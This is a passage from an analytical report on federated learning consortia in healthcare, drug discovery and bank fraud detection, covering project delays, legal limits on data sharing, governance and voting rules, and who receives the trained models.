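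The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) has built a second network more slowly. According to NCI's *Federated Learning*, a pilot with Oregon Health Sciences and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia showed that the method was workable. In 2025 NCI and three cancer centres in Hawaii, Florida and North Carolina tested the connections between their systems. In 2026 NCI is funding work at Moffitt, Wake Forest, the Medical University of South Carolina and the University of Texas in Houston.

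These four centres are adapting MedGemma, a medical AI model from Google, to match cancer patients with clinical trials that might accept them. They use LoRA, in which the original model stays fixed and each centre trains a small set of extra parameters. The centres combine only those parameters, so they send much less data than if they retrained the whole model. As with AISB and OpenFold3, the members start from a model that somebody else paid to build.

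NCI has not published results from this work either. It scheduled a September 2026 talk by the consortium's founder, Umit Topaloglu, on deployment timelines and failures across six cancer projects, but the announcement contains no figures (NCI, 2026).

### Where the time went

Synced (2020) reported that the EXAM collaboration had an accurate model in two weeks. The institutions started from a model that Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, had already developed. They used standard measurements that most hospitals record anyway, and Dayan and colleagues did little to make the data uniform. Ethics review was relatively light because the project used existing records. Five Mass General Brigham hospitals shared one approval, and the other 15 institutions each obtained their own. Every review board either waived patients' consent or exempted the study. The two weeks probably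 don't include these approvals or the work of extracting the data.

Other projects had a harder time before training began. RACOON needed a contract with each hospital on data processing and ethics, as well as terms for sharing models and for letting the platform's engineers work on site. Lawyers had to settle whether a trained model counts as patient data, and RACOON concluded that it doesn't. *Challenges in Implementing the Local Node Infrastructure* (Jacobs, Ehrengut and colleagues, 2023) describes the installation at Leipzig's university hospital and reports that negotiating data-sharing agreements under differing data protection laws significantly delayed research projects.

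Besides contracts, computing problems slowed the hospitals. Leipzig's existing server rack had room for only one graphics processor, and purchasing contracts can stop a hospital from buying the recommended equipment. RACOON also distributed its software in a format that Leipzig's system couldn't read directly, and converting it delayed several updates. Some of the six hospitals in Bujotzek and colleagues' study restricted internet access so tightly that the team had to supply a version of the platform that could be installed offline. Early training runs kept failing until the team traced some of the crashes to nightly backups and other routine maintenance by the hospitals' IT departments. Long video calls between engineers and local staff were the least effective way to fix problems.

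The slowest problems to find were in the data. RACOON's instructions for drawing outlines were too loose, so the hospitals used different methods, which made the joint model less accurate. FeTS gave every site a detailed guide with pictures of common mistakes, but one site still supplied faulty outlines. That site had only 46 cases, so the errors barely changed the joint model's overall score and the researchers noticed them only after training had ended. Each hospital had to check its own scans, whereas someone could have looked at them centrally if the data had been pooled.

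Each of these tasks also needs someone at every hospital with the time to do it. At FeTS, the organisers had interviews with the sites' security officers and dealt with many emails and calls. Six sites warned that they would be late, so the researchers used them as the test group. Pati and colleagues expect this much coordination to remain "a huge roadblock" unless software takes over some of it.

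Durations are scarce, but the dates give some idea:

- The Cancer AI Alliance took about a year to build its platform, and more than a year after the launch it appears to have published no pilot results.
- NCI spent 2025 testing connections and began the MedGemma work in 2026. The consortium's member agreement and bylaws were still unfinished that year.
- The German network to which RACOON belongs received its first grant in April 2020, and the six-hospital results appeared in 2024. Those four years are an upper limit, because the network did much else in that time.

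RACOON and the Cancer AI Alliance both hope to do the slow work once and then run many projects on the same system. That could work for contracts and software, which members can reuse. Data preparation is harder to reuse because a new disease usually needs new labels. RACOON's hospitals had gathered more than 16,000 chest scans by 2023, but the six hospitals in the federated study had to filter and check their scans before training on them.

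### Routine care and the next grant

In EXAM, the participating hospitals received the model, and Mass General Brigham planned to test it on new patients, but no report of routine use seems to have followed. The FeTS model is public and its software is free, yet a 2026 review, *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*, still says the FeTS approach "may become essential" for clinical trials across several hospitals. Wiqvist and colleagues list the lack of clinical use among the main limitations of their model, and the Cancer AI Alliance's pilots are intended only as proof of concept.

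Federated training may itself make the last step, from research to real use, harder. Hospitals and regulators will want to know why a model fails, but Dayan and colleagues could examine failures properly only at the largest of their three test hospitals because they had too little access to data at the other two. Good scores at the training sites also don't show that a model will work elsewhere, since tumour-outlining models often lose accuracy at hospitals with different scanners and patients. For this reason, *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, a later paper from the FeTS initiative, describes the move to real use as an open challenge.

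So far governments and technology companies have provided most of the funding. NVIDIA coordinated EXAM, Intel staff worked on FeTS, and the Cancer AI Alliance relies on companies that sell chips, cloud computing and consulting. Such companies benefit from showing that the technology works, and they may have less reason to contribute once they have shown it.

Germany has continued to fund RACOON's parent network, but at a falling annual rate. University of Oldenburg's *Network University Medicine* lists federal grants of €150 million for April 2020 to December 2021, €240 million for the next three and a half years, and €277 million for the five years to July 2030. These grants average about €86 million, €69 million and €55 million a year, and cover the whole network, not only RACOON. University Hospital Regensburg's *Network of University Medicine* reports that eight of the 42 projects funded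 in the first two phases became permanent research infrastructure. RACOON has secured an extension into the third phase as the network's imaging platform.

NCI wants its network to fund itself with revenue from its work. It has not named the customers, but drug companies looking for trial patients are an obvious possibility. If the trial-matching model works, the network may find a paying user for it sooner than for a diagnostic model, because a doctor can check a suggested match against the trial's entry rules before acting on it.

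## Why have banks mostly stopped at trials?

Drug companies and hospitals have trained joint models on real records, but the two best-known trials for banks used invented records. Neither trial appears to have led to a system that checks real payments. Five Dutch banks combined their customers' real transactions, but in 2024 they decided to close the venture.

### One chain of payments, several banks

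Suppose a fraudster talks a customer of bank A into sending €9,000 to an account at bank B. The account belongs to a money mule, someone who lets criminals use their account. The mule sends €3,000 to an account at each of banks C, D and E, and the account holders withdraw the cash. Bank A sees a customer make a payment, bank B sees money arrive and leave, and the other three each see a modest deposit. The pattern is obvious only to someone who can see the transactions at all five banks.

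Gan Kim Yong, who chairs Singapore's financial regulator, said that "a victim's money can pass through several institutions within minutes" (Chiang, 2026, *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*). Criminals deliberately spread their activity across banks. *Sandkasserapport* (2026), by the consultancy KPMG and Eika Gruppen, an alliance of nearly 50 Norwegian savings banks, describes customers who split their payments between banks to avoid setting off an alert at any one bank, and others who open an account at a new bank when the old one starts asking questions. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025) reports that when one British bank tightens its checks, criminals move to smaller banks and payment firms with weaker checks.

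Federated learning solves only part of this problem. It lets bank C learn from bank A's experience what fraud tends to look like, but it doesn't connect the payment at A with the deposit at C, so the model at C still has only a modest deposit to assess. To trace the money, somebody has to match records across banks, or one bank has to ask another about a particular account.

### Swift's experiments

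Swift, a cooperative owned by its members, carries payment messages between more than 11,500 financial institutions. In May 2024 it announced two experiments (Swift, 2024). The first added an AI model to Payment Controls, Swift's existing service for spotting suspicious payments. The model drew on past activity on the Swift network, and Swift planned to test it on customers' live traffic. In the second, banks would share what they knew about fraud.

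*Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes a joint model whose training starts from Swift's model for flagging unusual payments and draws on each bank's record of past frauds. Swift orchestrates the training, and its server combines the updates inside a sealed-off part of the hardware, which is meant to keep even the machine's operator from looking in. Each bank then gets the improved model and can run it on its own payments.

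Swift (2025) published the results in September 2025. Thirteen institutions took part, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. In one test, they used privacy technology to check information about suspicious accounts with one another in real time, as bank C would need to do. In the other, they trained the federated model on ten million artificial transactions, and it was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

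Swift said it would recruit more participants and then run a second phase on real transactions. More than a year later, no results from that phase seem to have appeared, and there is no sign of live use. A system could be running privately, since banks have reasons not to advertise how they catch criminals, but Swift announced its first results prominently and would probably do the same for better ones.

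The Payment Controls experiment went faster. Swift launched the AI version early in 2025 as a service for small and medium-sized institutions. The service did not need federation because the payment messages already pass through Swift.

### What artificial payments can show

Artificial data let banks test the technology without putting customers at risk. They can find out whether thirteen institutions can connect to one server and how much encryption slows the system. In GTR's *Swift signs up major banks to AI fraud prevention pilots*, a Swift spokesperson said the pilot would also check whether anyone could reconstruct the data from the trained model, which is best tested on artificial data first.

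The size of the gain is harder to trust because whoever generates the synthetic data decides what fraud looks like and how it spreads across banks. If they plant schemes that span several banks, a joint model will beat a single bank's model, but the margin depends on how many they plant. Real fraudsters also change their methods when banks catch on, and real records contain unlabelled frauds that nobody noticed.

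Even when banks notice a fraud, they may label it differently. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) argues that the American payments industry has plenty of fraud data but no agreement on what the data mean. If one bank records a case as a scam and another as a customer dispute, the joint model learns from contradictory examples. Germany's radiology network had a similar problem when its hospitals outlined lung damage in different ways.

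"Twice as effective" also leaves out false alarms. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, so ten million payments include 1,000 frauds. A bank's own model catches 300 of them and the joint model catches 600. If each model wrongly flags 0.5% of honest payments, each produces about 50,000 false alarms. That is 167 false alarms per fraud caught for the bank's own model and 83 for the joint model. But if the joint model flags twice as many honest payments, its ratio is also 167. Swift's announcements include neither the starting detection rate nor the false-alarm rate.

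Project Aurora, an anti-money-laundering project run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, measured false alarms. *Project Aurora Phase 2* summarises the first phase, which used artificial payments between more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. When the institutions analysed payments together, they detected three times as much laundering as when each worked alone, with up to 80% fewer false alarms.

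These figures have the same weakness as Swift's, because the designers put the laundering patterns into the data. The simulated institutions were also small, averaging about 5,300 accounts each, while a large bank has millions. BIS says that "more work is needed". The first phase ended in 2023, and in July 2025 BIS still listed the second as under way. BIS aims to use the second phase to test ideas in real settings, which could lead to a pilot.

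Another BIS project looked for crime at the level of the payment system. The operator of a system that settles payments for many banks can see a chain of transfers that no single bank can, so it might spot the mule's transfers without any bank handing over extra records. Swift's Payment Controls has the same advantage.

### The Dutch banks that pooled

Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) was a company set up by ING, ABN AMRO, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank. According to The Paypers' *Five Dutch banks partner to fight against money laundering*, it was meant to find unusual payment patterns that no bank could identify by itself. It worked alongside each bank's own monitoring, and the banks cooperated with the finance and justice ministries, the fiscal police and the Dutch financial intelligence unit, which receives reports of suspicious payments.

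Unlike Swift's trial, which used federated learning, TMNL pooled data. The banks replaced customers' identities with codes and sent their transactions to TMNL, which analysed them in one place. An analyst there could follow money from an ING account to a Rabobank account, which plain federated learning doesn't allow. But pooling also meant that a new company held payment records of customers whom nobody suspected of anything.

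In February 2024 the newspaper *Financieel Dagblad* reported that this arrangement didn't comply with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation (cited in Mondaq, *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*). That July the banks decided to wind TMNL down because they judged its model incompatible with the regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). They said they would look for a model that complied with the new law. TMNL's former head, Norbert Siegers, later gave the same reason for the closure.

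The regulation would not take effect for another three years, and the Dutch financial intelligence unit called the decision to wind down TMNL "premature" (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Dutch FIU laments ‘premature’ wind down of TMNL*). But the banks would have had to keep paying for a system they expected to rebuild or abandon by 2027, so they may have closed it early as much for business reasons as for legal ones.

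### What the law allows

Three kinds of rules restrict what banks can tell one another. Bank secrecy rules forbid them to disclose customers' affairs. Data protection law requires a legal ground for any use of personal data and limits that use to what is necessary. The ban on tipping off forbids a bank to tell a customer or an outsider that it is investigating possible laundering, in case the suspect moves the money.

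The clearest account of how these rules work together comes from Norway. In 2025 its financial regulator and data protection authority advised several banks in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which regulators help a project work out what the law permits. The banks and their partners then wrote two reports on the results. Both groups wanted more freedom to share, but their conclusions reflect months of discussion with the regulators.

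The first report covers payment fraud, losses to which rose by 32% in Norway between 2023 and 2024. *Datadeling for å bekjempe bedrageri* (2026), by DNB, Nordea, SpareBank 1, Eika Gruppen and Norsk Regnesentral, concludes that banks already have considerable room to share data. An exception to bank secrecy lets payment firms exchange payment information when this is necessary to prevent, investigate or expose payment fraud. The exception includes romance and investment scams, in which the victim makes the payment willingly, and using it requires no decision by the bank's board.

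The banks also asked whether warning another bank about a possible mule would break the ban on tipping off, and concluded that it normally wouldn't. The account's owner may have been careless or deceived, in which case the laundering rules may not require an investigation, so the bank that receives the warning can't infer that one is under way.

The banks plan to start by sharing information manually and to build a central hub later. With manual sharing, each bank is responsible for its own use of the data. With a hub, the banks would be joint controllers, deciding together how and why to use the data and sharing legal responsibility for it. They would need an agreement on who does what, rules on access and deletion, and an assessment of the privacy risks. The banks may later analyse the data jointly, which would come closest to a shared model, but they haven't examined whether this is legal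 or discussed it with the regulators.

Money laundering is harder, as KPMG and Eika found. The law lets banks exchange customer information once one of them has opened a formal investigation, if the investigation requires it. Eika could therefore build a system in which an investigator first reviews an alarm using only their own bank's data. If the case goes further, the system shows which other Eika banks hold data on the people involved, and the investigator requests the kinds of data needed. The other banks release the data at once, under an agreement they all signed beforehand. The financial regulator saw no obstacle to such an agreement.

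But banks can't pool ordinary transactions to find suspects, because the law requires a suspicion before they share. In a chain like the one from A to E, no suspicion would arise until the banks had shared their data.

| What banks want to share | Norwegian law in early 2026 | Under the proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Details of a suspected payment fraud | Allowed | Allowed, and extended to other economic crime |
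| Customer data during a laundering investigation | Allowed when necessary | Little change |
| A register of customers flagged for fraud | Narrow and legally risky | Clearly allowed, in KPMG and Eika's view |
| Attempts by one person to open many accounts at once | Not allowed before there is a suspicion | Possibly allowed, with strict limits |
| Selected payments by customers nobody suspects | Not allowed | KPMG and Eika expect so, but did not discuss it with the data protection authority |

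The proposed change would let banks share information when necessary to prevent or uncover economic crime, and would drop the current requirements for a board decision and a "special case". It would keep the ban on tipping off, so banks could be freer to warn one another about fraud than about laundering.

The EU's new regulation, which largely applies from 10 July 2027 according to KPMG's *AML RegRadar* (2025), provides in Article 75 for partnerships in which banks exchange information. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) describes more room for collaboration under the EU package, and the Norwegian banks also expect partnership members to be able to share more. Regulators still have to settle the details, and the Norwegian banks expect further standards and guidelines until summer 2027.

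The Dutch banks closed TMNL because of a regulation that others welcome for allowing more sharing. The reactions likely differ because a partnership suited to exchanging information about particular customers may not permit banks to screen everyone's payments.

The United States has also moved towards more sharing. In June 2026 its financial crime agency, FinCEN, clarified what banks may share to stop scams (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, welcomed this but wants Congress to write the protection for such sharing into law, presumably because an agency can withdraw its own guidance.

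### Law, incentives or evidence?

Law best explains why TMNL ended and why Norway lacks joint detection of money laundering. It explains less about why banks have mostly stopped at trials in fraud detection. Major British banks have shared data on fraudulent applications since 2004, through a syndicate run by the data company Jaywing. Norwegian banks had a broad right to exchange payment information, but by their own account they shared very little.

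The law also doesn't clearly explain why Swift's federated model has stayed in the laboratory, since customer records would never leave the banks. But federated training on real payments still uses personal data, and model updates can reveal something about the underlying records. Finterai, a Norwegian start-up, took a federated design for laundering detection through an earlier sandbox to get answers to such legal questions.

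Weak incentives explain more of the fraud case. International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) notes that banks are often expected to compensate victims even when the fraud starts elsewhere. In the earlier example, bank A might have to refund its customer, while the most useful evidence is at bank B, whose customer lost nothing. Unless the rules make B share the cost, B gains little by warning A. A bank with strong defences may even benefit when criminals move to its competitors, so it may be reluctant to contribute to a model that would help those competitors.

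Individual employees also have reasons not to share information. In Norway, sharing is voluntary in both fraud and laundering cases, but an employee who through gross negligence breaks the ban on tipping off can face a fine or, in special circumstances, up to a year in prison. KPMG and Eika expect this to make some institutions hold back even where the law allows sharing. Hafsmoe and Bull-Berg (2026), who work for Nordea and DNB, list "fear?" and "culture?" among the possible barriers in *Sandkassearbeidet med Finanstilsynet og Datatilsynet*, a presentation on the fraud project.

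Thin evidence makes both of the other problems worse. A bank manager who has to justify the cost of a joint model can point to results from Swift and BIS, but not to any real fraud that either system caught. Regulators lack the same evidence. Data protection law allows sharing only when it is necessary, which is hard to establish without knowing how well the sharing works. A real test would supply that evidence, but the banks need legal permission to run one.

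A regulator is well placed to break this circle, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore is trying to. It is leading a trial in which five banks pool transaction data so that AI models can look for patterns no single bank can see. Gan describes what seems to be a pool like TMNL's and doesn't mention federated learning. Chiang reports no results yet from the five banks. The authority will begin designing a larger system, including its governance, in early 2027.

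## Who decides what is trained, and on whose data?

When the Monetary Authority of Singapore starts designing its larger system in 2027, it will have to decide which banks may join, what they may do with the results and who may change the software. Federated consortia face the same questions. Because each member keeps its own records, it has final say over its own data. Most other decisions bind every member, and whoever runs the server can make some of them alone unless the members have arranged to prevent it.

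### Six decisions

A consortium has to decide on:

- Admission: who may join, and what a new member must contribute.
- Purpose: what the model should predict, and what the members may use it for.
- Code: which software runs on the members' computers, and who may change it.
- Data standard: which records qualify, and how members label and format them.
- Weighting: how much each member's update counts in the average.
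- Release: when the model is good enough to use, and who receives it.

GovTech Singapore recommends formal sign-off on the purpose, new members, the choice of privacy protections, and the release and live use of a model. The list omits weighting and code changes, perhaps because they look like engineering decisions. But weighting determines whose patients or compounds the model learns most from, and a code change can alter what leaves a member's computers.

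The companies in MELLODDY used experiments to decide how to weight each company in the joint model. Oldenhof and colleagues explain that the platform could weight companies by their data or more equally, and that the joint model did better with weighting by data. To decide whether to adopt options like this in the real run, companies first ran simulations on their own computers, splitting public data and their own among imaginary partners.

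Experiments help less with admission because the members' interests differ. Barbereau and colleagues point out that accuracy levels off as a federation grows, so early members may argue that latecomers contribute less. In the German radiology study, three hospitals even did slightly worse after three others joined. The newcomers did better, but the vote on admission usually belongs to existing members.

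### Who runs the server

Barbereau and colleagues classify federations by whether the members compete, whether a central server combines the updates, and who owns the model. They found two types of organisation in use and expect three more to appear.

| Type | Who orchestrates | Example | What the orchestrator could do unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | A member, or a body the members trust | FeTS, RACOON | Favour some members in the averaging, or set a timetable that suits its own staff |
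| In-house | The company that owns the product | Gboard, Google's phone keyboard | Change any rule, since users have no seat |
| Joint venture (expected) | A new company that the members own together | None found | Put selling the model ahead of the members' own needs |
| Third party (expected) | A regulator, central bank or other outsider | None found | Use what it learns for another purpose, such as supervising the members |
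| Decentralised autonomous organisation (expected) | Software on a shared ledger, which applies rules the participants vote on | None found | Nobody is in charge, so whoever writes the software or holds the most votes could set the rules |

The risks in the last column arise because the orchestrator controls averaging, timing and security. The types rest on thin evidence from a workshop, conversations with 15 experts, and four applications that the researchers judged mature. TMNL, the Dutch banks' monitoring company, took the form of a joint venture, but it would not count as an example because it pooled data.

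"Consortium" also covers different arrangements. A French start-up, Owkin, ran the server for MELLODDY's ten drug companies, and a software vendor runs AISB. In the Cancer AI Alliance, one of the four member hospitals coordinates the others. TuneLab doesn't fit any type well because Eli Lilly supplies the models, runs the platform and chooses the terms, which makes TuneLab close to in-house training on other companies' data.

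### Founders and committees

Barbereau and colleagues observe that whoever starts a collaboration usually controls it, because the founder proposes the structure that everyone else joins. The Cancer AI Alliance fits this pattern. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024), Fred Hutch, which coordinates the alliance, also led its formation and initial funding. Jeff Leek of Fred Hutch, the alliance's founder and scientific director, sits on its steering committee (Cancer AI Alliance).

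The other centres have some influence to balance Fred Hutch's. MSK has two representatives on the steering committee, and each centre has two of the eight pilots. Fred Hutch's *Cancer centers launch Cancer AI Alliance to unlock discoveries, transform care* (2024) describes a governing committee of cancer-centre representatives that would set the criteria for new members. The technology companies that support the alliance had no seats under that plan. The alliance doesn't appear to have published its voting rules, so outsiders can't tell whether three centres could overrule Fred Hutch.

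Four centres in the National Cancer Institute's network are already adapting a model together, although the network has not finished its rules. The institute and the participating centres have been drafting a member agreement and a transactional agreement, which will set out rules and procedures, and bylaws, which will describe the committees.

*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) draws on the network's first year. One hospital, the "prime site", sets up the network and is responsible for the model. The paper proposes a committee with representatives from the sites, which would approve the software and certify each model before training. It also suggests that the site with the most experience of governing AI should lead the evaluation. If that site is the prime site, it would both build the model and lead the review of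 it.

EUCAIM, a European network of cancer image collections, has a more elaborate entry procedure. An institution that wants to contribute data applies to an access committee. A technical board checks its computers, its method of removing patients' identities and the quality of its data, while an ethical and legal board checks the documents. The access committee combines their findings into a report, and the management board and steering committee decide (EUCAIM's *Governance*). This makes it hard for one founder to favor its allies, but several bodies have to act before a hospital can join.

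Committees made up of institutions leave out the patients whose records they use. One exception is STRONG-AYA, a European network for adolescents and young adults with cancer. Its paper, *A Blueprint for National and International Healthcare Data Ecosystems*, describes fixing each analysis in advance and publishing the code. Because each hospital controls its own records, it can also let patients opt in or out of particular analyses.

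### How MELLODDY limited its operator

MELLODDY's members were competitors, and they designed the system so that they had to trust Owkin very little. Each drug company had an account on Amazon's cloud, where it stored its data and trained its copy of the model. Owkin managed the account that combined the updates, and Kubermatic, a Hamburg software firm, managed another for shared services such as the code repository. The platform enforced each partner's role through software permissions, so only training jobs running in a company's own account could use its data.

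The encryption also kept Owkin from reading the results. Ordinary secure aggregation reveals the sum of the updates to the server. MELLODDY's companies added a number known only to them to each value they sent, so Owkin's server could add up the updates without Owkin seeing the total. The companies removed the number afterwards.

An outside security firm, Cirosec, audited the platform. Security experts at each drug company then reviewed the findings and the code, and every partner signed off. After that, at least three drug companies had to review any change to the code before it went live. VentureBeat reported that a private blockchain also recorded operations, with copies of the ledger held across the drug companies, so Owkin did not have the only record.

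These checks dealt with security, so a code change could pass all three reviews and still favour some companies' compounds over others if the reviewers looked only for leaks. Oldenhof and colleagues relied on self-interest to deter sabotage, reasoning that a company that fed in false data would damage its own model more than anyone else's. This argument is weaker for a company that cares more about holding back its rivals than about the joint model.

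The checks also slowed routine work. Only one named contact at each company could enter its environment, so when something broke, engineers elsewhere had to talk that person through the repair without seeing the system. The team had to plan around time zones and working hours, and one company's mistake could force all the others to repeat steps.

Bottomly and colleagues expect a similar conflict among hospitals over whether the site that designed a model may run its own custom code at the others. Administrators at those sites see unknown code as a threat to patient data. But if they forbid it, the designers depend on staff at every other site to make each small correction. MELLODDY's rule is a workable compromise because designers can still make changes, but other members see them first.

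### Rules that software enforces

AISB gives its members more choice over what they join. According to Apheris, members sign up one project at a time, and participants receive the resulting model. Each company also sets a policy for its own data. Apheris' *Data-driven AI at the forefront of research* describes how a company can list the computations it permits for each data set and user, and the software checks requests against that list. A member can therefore allow training on its protein structures and refuse everything else, without asking the other eight.

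Some hospital systems apply the same idea to whole studies. *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (2026) describes a platform that treats each study as a separate federation with its own participants. The platform blocks any action that no rule explicitly allows. Hospitals can later check who requested a training run, when, and under which policy, using a signed log that staff can add to but not edit.

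Fenoglio, Nieroda and colleagues (2026), in *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration*, tested separate permissions for contributing to a model and using it. They simulated two hospitals with public images of bowel tissue, then admitted a third as a "sponsored contributor", which could send updates but was not allowed to use the finished model. Their software took about a thousandth of a second to allow or refuse each request, and it refused when the third hospital tried to use the model.

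With the third hospital's updates, the model's average detection rate for cancer-related tissue rose from 50.2% to 67.4%. That hospital, a simulated newcomer, made the largest visible difference but did not receive the model. Software can reliably enforce such a rule, but the members still have to negotiate it, and a real hospital would probably want something in return.

### The cost of a veto

The simplest way to protect every member is to require unanimous decisions. Suppose each member approves a proposal with probability $p$, independently of the others. With $n$ members, the chance that all approve is

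$$P(\text{all approve}) = p^n$$

If each member says yes nine times in ten, four members agree 66% of the time and ten members only 35%. For ten members to agree 90% of the time, each would have to approve about 99% of proposals. Looser rules make a large difference:

| Rule | 4 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must approve | 66% | 35% |
| One member may refuse | 95% | 74% |
| Two-thirds must approve | 95% | 99% |

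A consortium that needs unanimity on all six decisions would pass them all at the first attempt 8% of the time with four members and about 0.18% of the time with ten. In practice, members amend a rejected proposal and try again. If every attempt had the same odds, ten members would need about three attempts per decision on average, and four members about one and a half. At a month per attempt, with the decisions taken one after another, that is about 17 months for ten members and nine for four.

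The formula's weak point is its assumption that members decide independently. Members talk to one another, and one company's approval may reassure the rest, which makes agreement more likely than the formula implies. All ten of MELLODDY's companies did sign off on the platform. But agreement can also become less likely, because members may raise different objections and an amendment that satisfies one can upset another.

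Real projects suggest that the delay is serious. Kuo and colleagues found that cross-silo projects most often fail when members negotiate over costs, privacy and incentives. Terms that work for one group don't carry over easily to the next because each has different requirements. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, look back on three years with nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. Technical decisions needed negotiation among several partners, each model update needed a security review, and the group spent months on a common model and a code of conduct.

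Much of the negotiation may concern the central server. In *Anonymization, accountability, and access*, an interview study of federated health networks, one participant recalled that lawyers in different countries were slow to approve the agreement because of questions about who could access the server and what its hosts would be responsible for, not because of the individual hospitals' systems.

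Majority voting is faster, but it can expose a member to risks it voted against. A consortium can limit this by voting only on matters that members can't settle separately, as AISB does by letting members choose which projects to join. If each of its nine members independently had a one-half chance of wanting a given project, all nine would want it only once in 512 cases, but at least four, the number of companies in AISB Bind, would want it about three times in four. However, a smaller group trains on less data.

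Members can delegate urgent decisions to a smaller group. Project GENIE, a cancer data registry that does not use federated learning, has a steering committee with one representative from each institution and a smaller executive committee for decisions that can't wait (AACR). A federated consortium might use an executive committee for security patches, but it would be poorly suited to deciding on a new member or a new purpose.

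### Waiting for the slowest member

A member can delay a consortium's training without voting against it. When training is synchronised, the next round starts only after every member's update has arrived. In an example from Apheris, four companies finish each round in two minutes and a fifth takes 24 seconds longer. The delay adds up to 40 minutes over 100 rounds and more than three hours over 500. If each company used 16 graphics processors, as in AISB's first project, 64 processors at the four faster companies would sit idle during each wait, a total of about 43 processor-hours per 100 rounds.

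Losing forty minutes in a month-long run is a nuisance, but a failure is much worse, because the whole cycle stops if one company's system can't run. As with votes, the probabilities multiply, so five systems that each work 98% of the time will all be working only about 90% of the time, if their faults are independent. A member that wanted concessions could also threaten to pull out mid-run, after the others have paid for their computing time.

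The orchestrator could avoid the wait by averaging whatever updates have arrived. Faster companies would then send more updates and have more influence over the model. Apheris chose synchronised training mainly so that all five companies would contribute equally.

Apheris uses an entry rule to limit a company's power to delay training. A company joins a training cycle only after it has put its computing capacity in place, tested its installation and finished its security approvals. A company that isn't ready waits for the next cycle, and the others start without it. FeTS did something similar when it used six late hospitals as a test group.

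Under the rule, a company that misses a deadline delays only itself. But a company that is slow for good reasons, such as a careful security department, may miss that cycle's model altogether, since the model goes to those who take part. The rule also gives some power to whoever judges readiness. Apheris probably has a large say in that judgment, since it managed the checklist of approvals and deployment steps.

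The rule applies only at the start. Once a cycle is running, every member still depends on all the others. In AISB's early runs, network speeds varied a lot between companies, and engineers from Amazon, Apheris and the companies had to work together to find and remove the bottleneck. MELLODDY had even less flexibility, because its privacy protections required every company to stay connected throughout.

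### Can a paid orchestrator stay neutral?

Apheris describes its role in AISB as "neutral by design". It has no drugs of its own to favour, and the companies that take part in a project own the resulting weights. An orchestrator that is also a member, like Fred Hutch, can't claim to have no stake of its own. But besides running the server, Apheris helps the companies agree on the science, plans the projects and handles contracts and approvals.

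Apheris trains models on drug companies' data and delivers them to discovery teams, and membership of an AISB project can involve licence fees, so it gains from having more projects and members on its platform. It would therefore have reason to want a tenth company to join, even though an existing member might prefer to keep that company out to protect its own lead over competitors.

Leaving Apheris would also take the members a lot of work. Each company in the first project had to vet the software, install it behind its own security systems and open a controlled connection to the server. The policies that protect each company's data also run in Apheris's software. Every company would have to do all of this again with a new operator. Kuo and colleagues list reluctance to switch systems among the obstacles to adopting federated learning, and the same reluctance could keep members with an operator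 they no longer like.

The members do have some protection against Apheris abusing its position during a project. Apheris built its system on NVIDIA FLARE, which is open-source, and the first project started from an openly available model, so another firm could build a replacement. The companies would also keep the weights they already have. Apheris has more power between projects, when somebody has to propose the next model, find the partners and draft the terms.

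A few months after MELLODDY published its results, Owkin released the platform's software as open source and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation (pharmaphorum). The project's ten companies no longer needed Owkin's permission to use the software, but they don't appear to have trained together again. Owkin now calls itself an "agentic AI company" and sells an AI scientist for drug research.

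The end of public funding probably mattered too, so this case alone is weak evidence. But it suggests that members depend on an operator more for bringing them together than for its code. A contract can reduce this dependence by letting the members appoint another operator and requiring the old one to hand over the settings, logs and documents. Apheris doesn't appear to have published AISB's contract, so it is unclear whether the members have such a right.

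Barbereau and colleagues see another possibility in the new high-performance computing centres that big technology companies don't own. Such a centre could provide computing on demand and run the training without competing with the members. If it earned its income by selling computing time, it would have much the same reason as Apheris to keep its customers. A publicly funded centre would have less reason to lock members in, but it would depend on government budgets, as RACOON's parent network does.

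## Who gets the model, and how are the gains divided?

Most consortia use simple rules for who may use the model. None of the drug or hospital projects appears to pay members according to how much their data improved it. Measuring this takes a lot of computation, and the encryption that protects members' updates also hides who contributed what. Game theory suggests that equal shares work best among members of similar size that don't compete closely, which roughly describes the drug companies in AISB.

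### Four access rules

Contracts usually separate background intellectual property (IP), which members bring in, from foreground IP, which the joint work creates. In a federated consortium, the background IP is mainly data, and members keep it. The foreground IP, meaning the trained model and whatever people discover with it, is harder to negotiate.

In AISB, the companies that take part in a project own its weights, and Apheris reports that their contract separates background from foreground IP. Network members that did not join the OpenFold3 project have no stated right to its model. In 2025 there were no plans to offer the model beyond member companies, according to a *Nature* report that Human Progress quotes. The plan was to publish only its performance (Drug Discovery Online, 2025). Anyone can still use the version of OpenFold3 that academic researchers supplied, but the companies kept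 the version they improved.

Equal access was easy to accept because no company had contributed far more data than the rest. Apheris reports that each of the five companies contributed several thousand structures.

Apheris offers wider rights in a newer group that it runs with the laboratory company Ginkgo Datapoints. Apheris' *Developability models you can trust on your own antibodies* describes a plan to test 10,000 antibodies under one set of protocols and train a model on the results. Members will get the weights and code, and can train their own models on the whole data set without seeing one another's antibody sequences. Each member owns its sequences and their test results, and may use any model it builds "internally, without restriction", which seems not to cover selling it.

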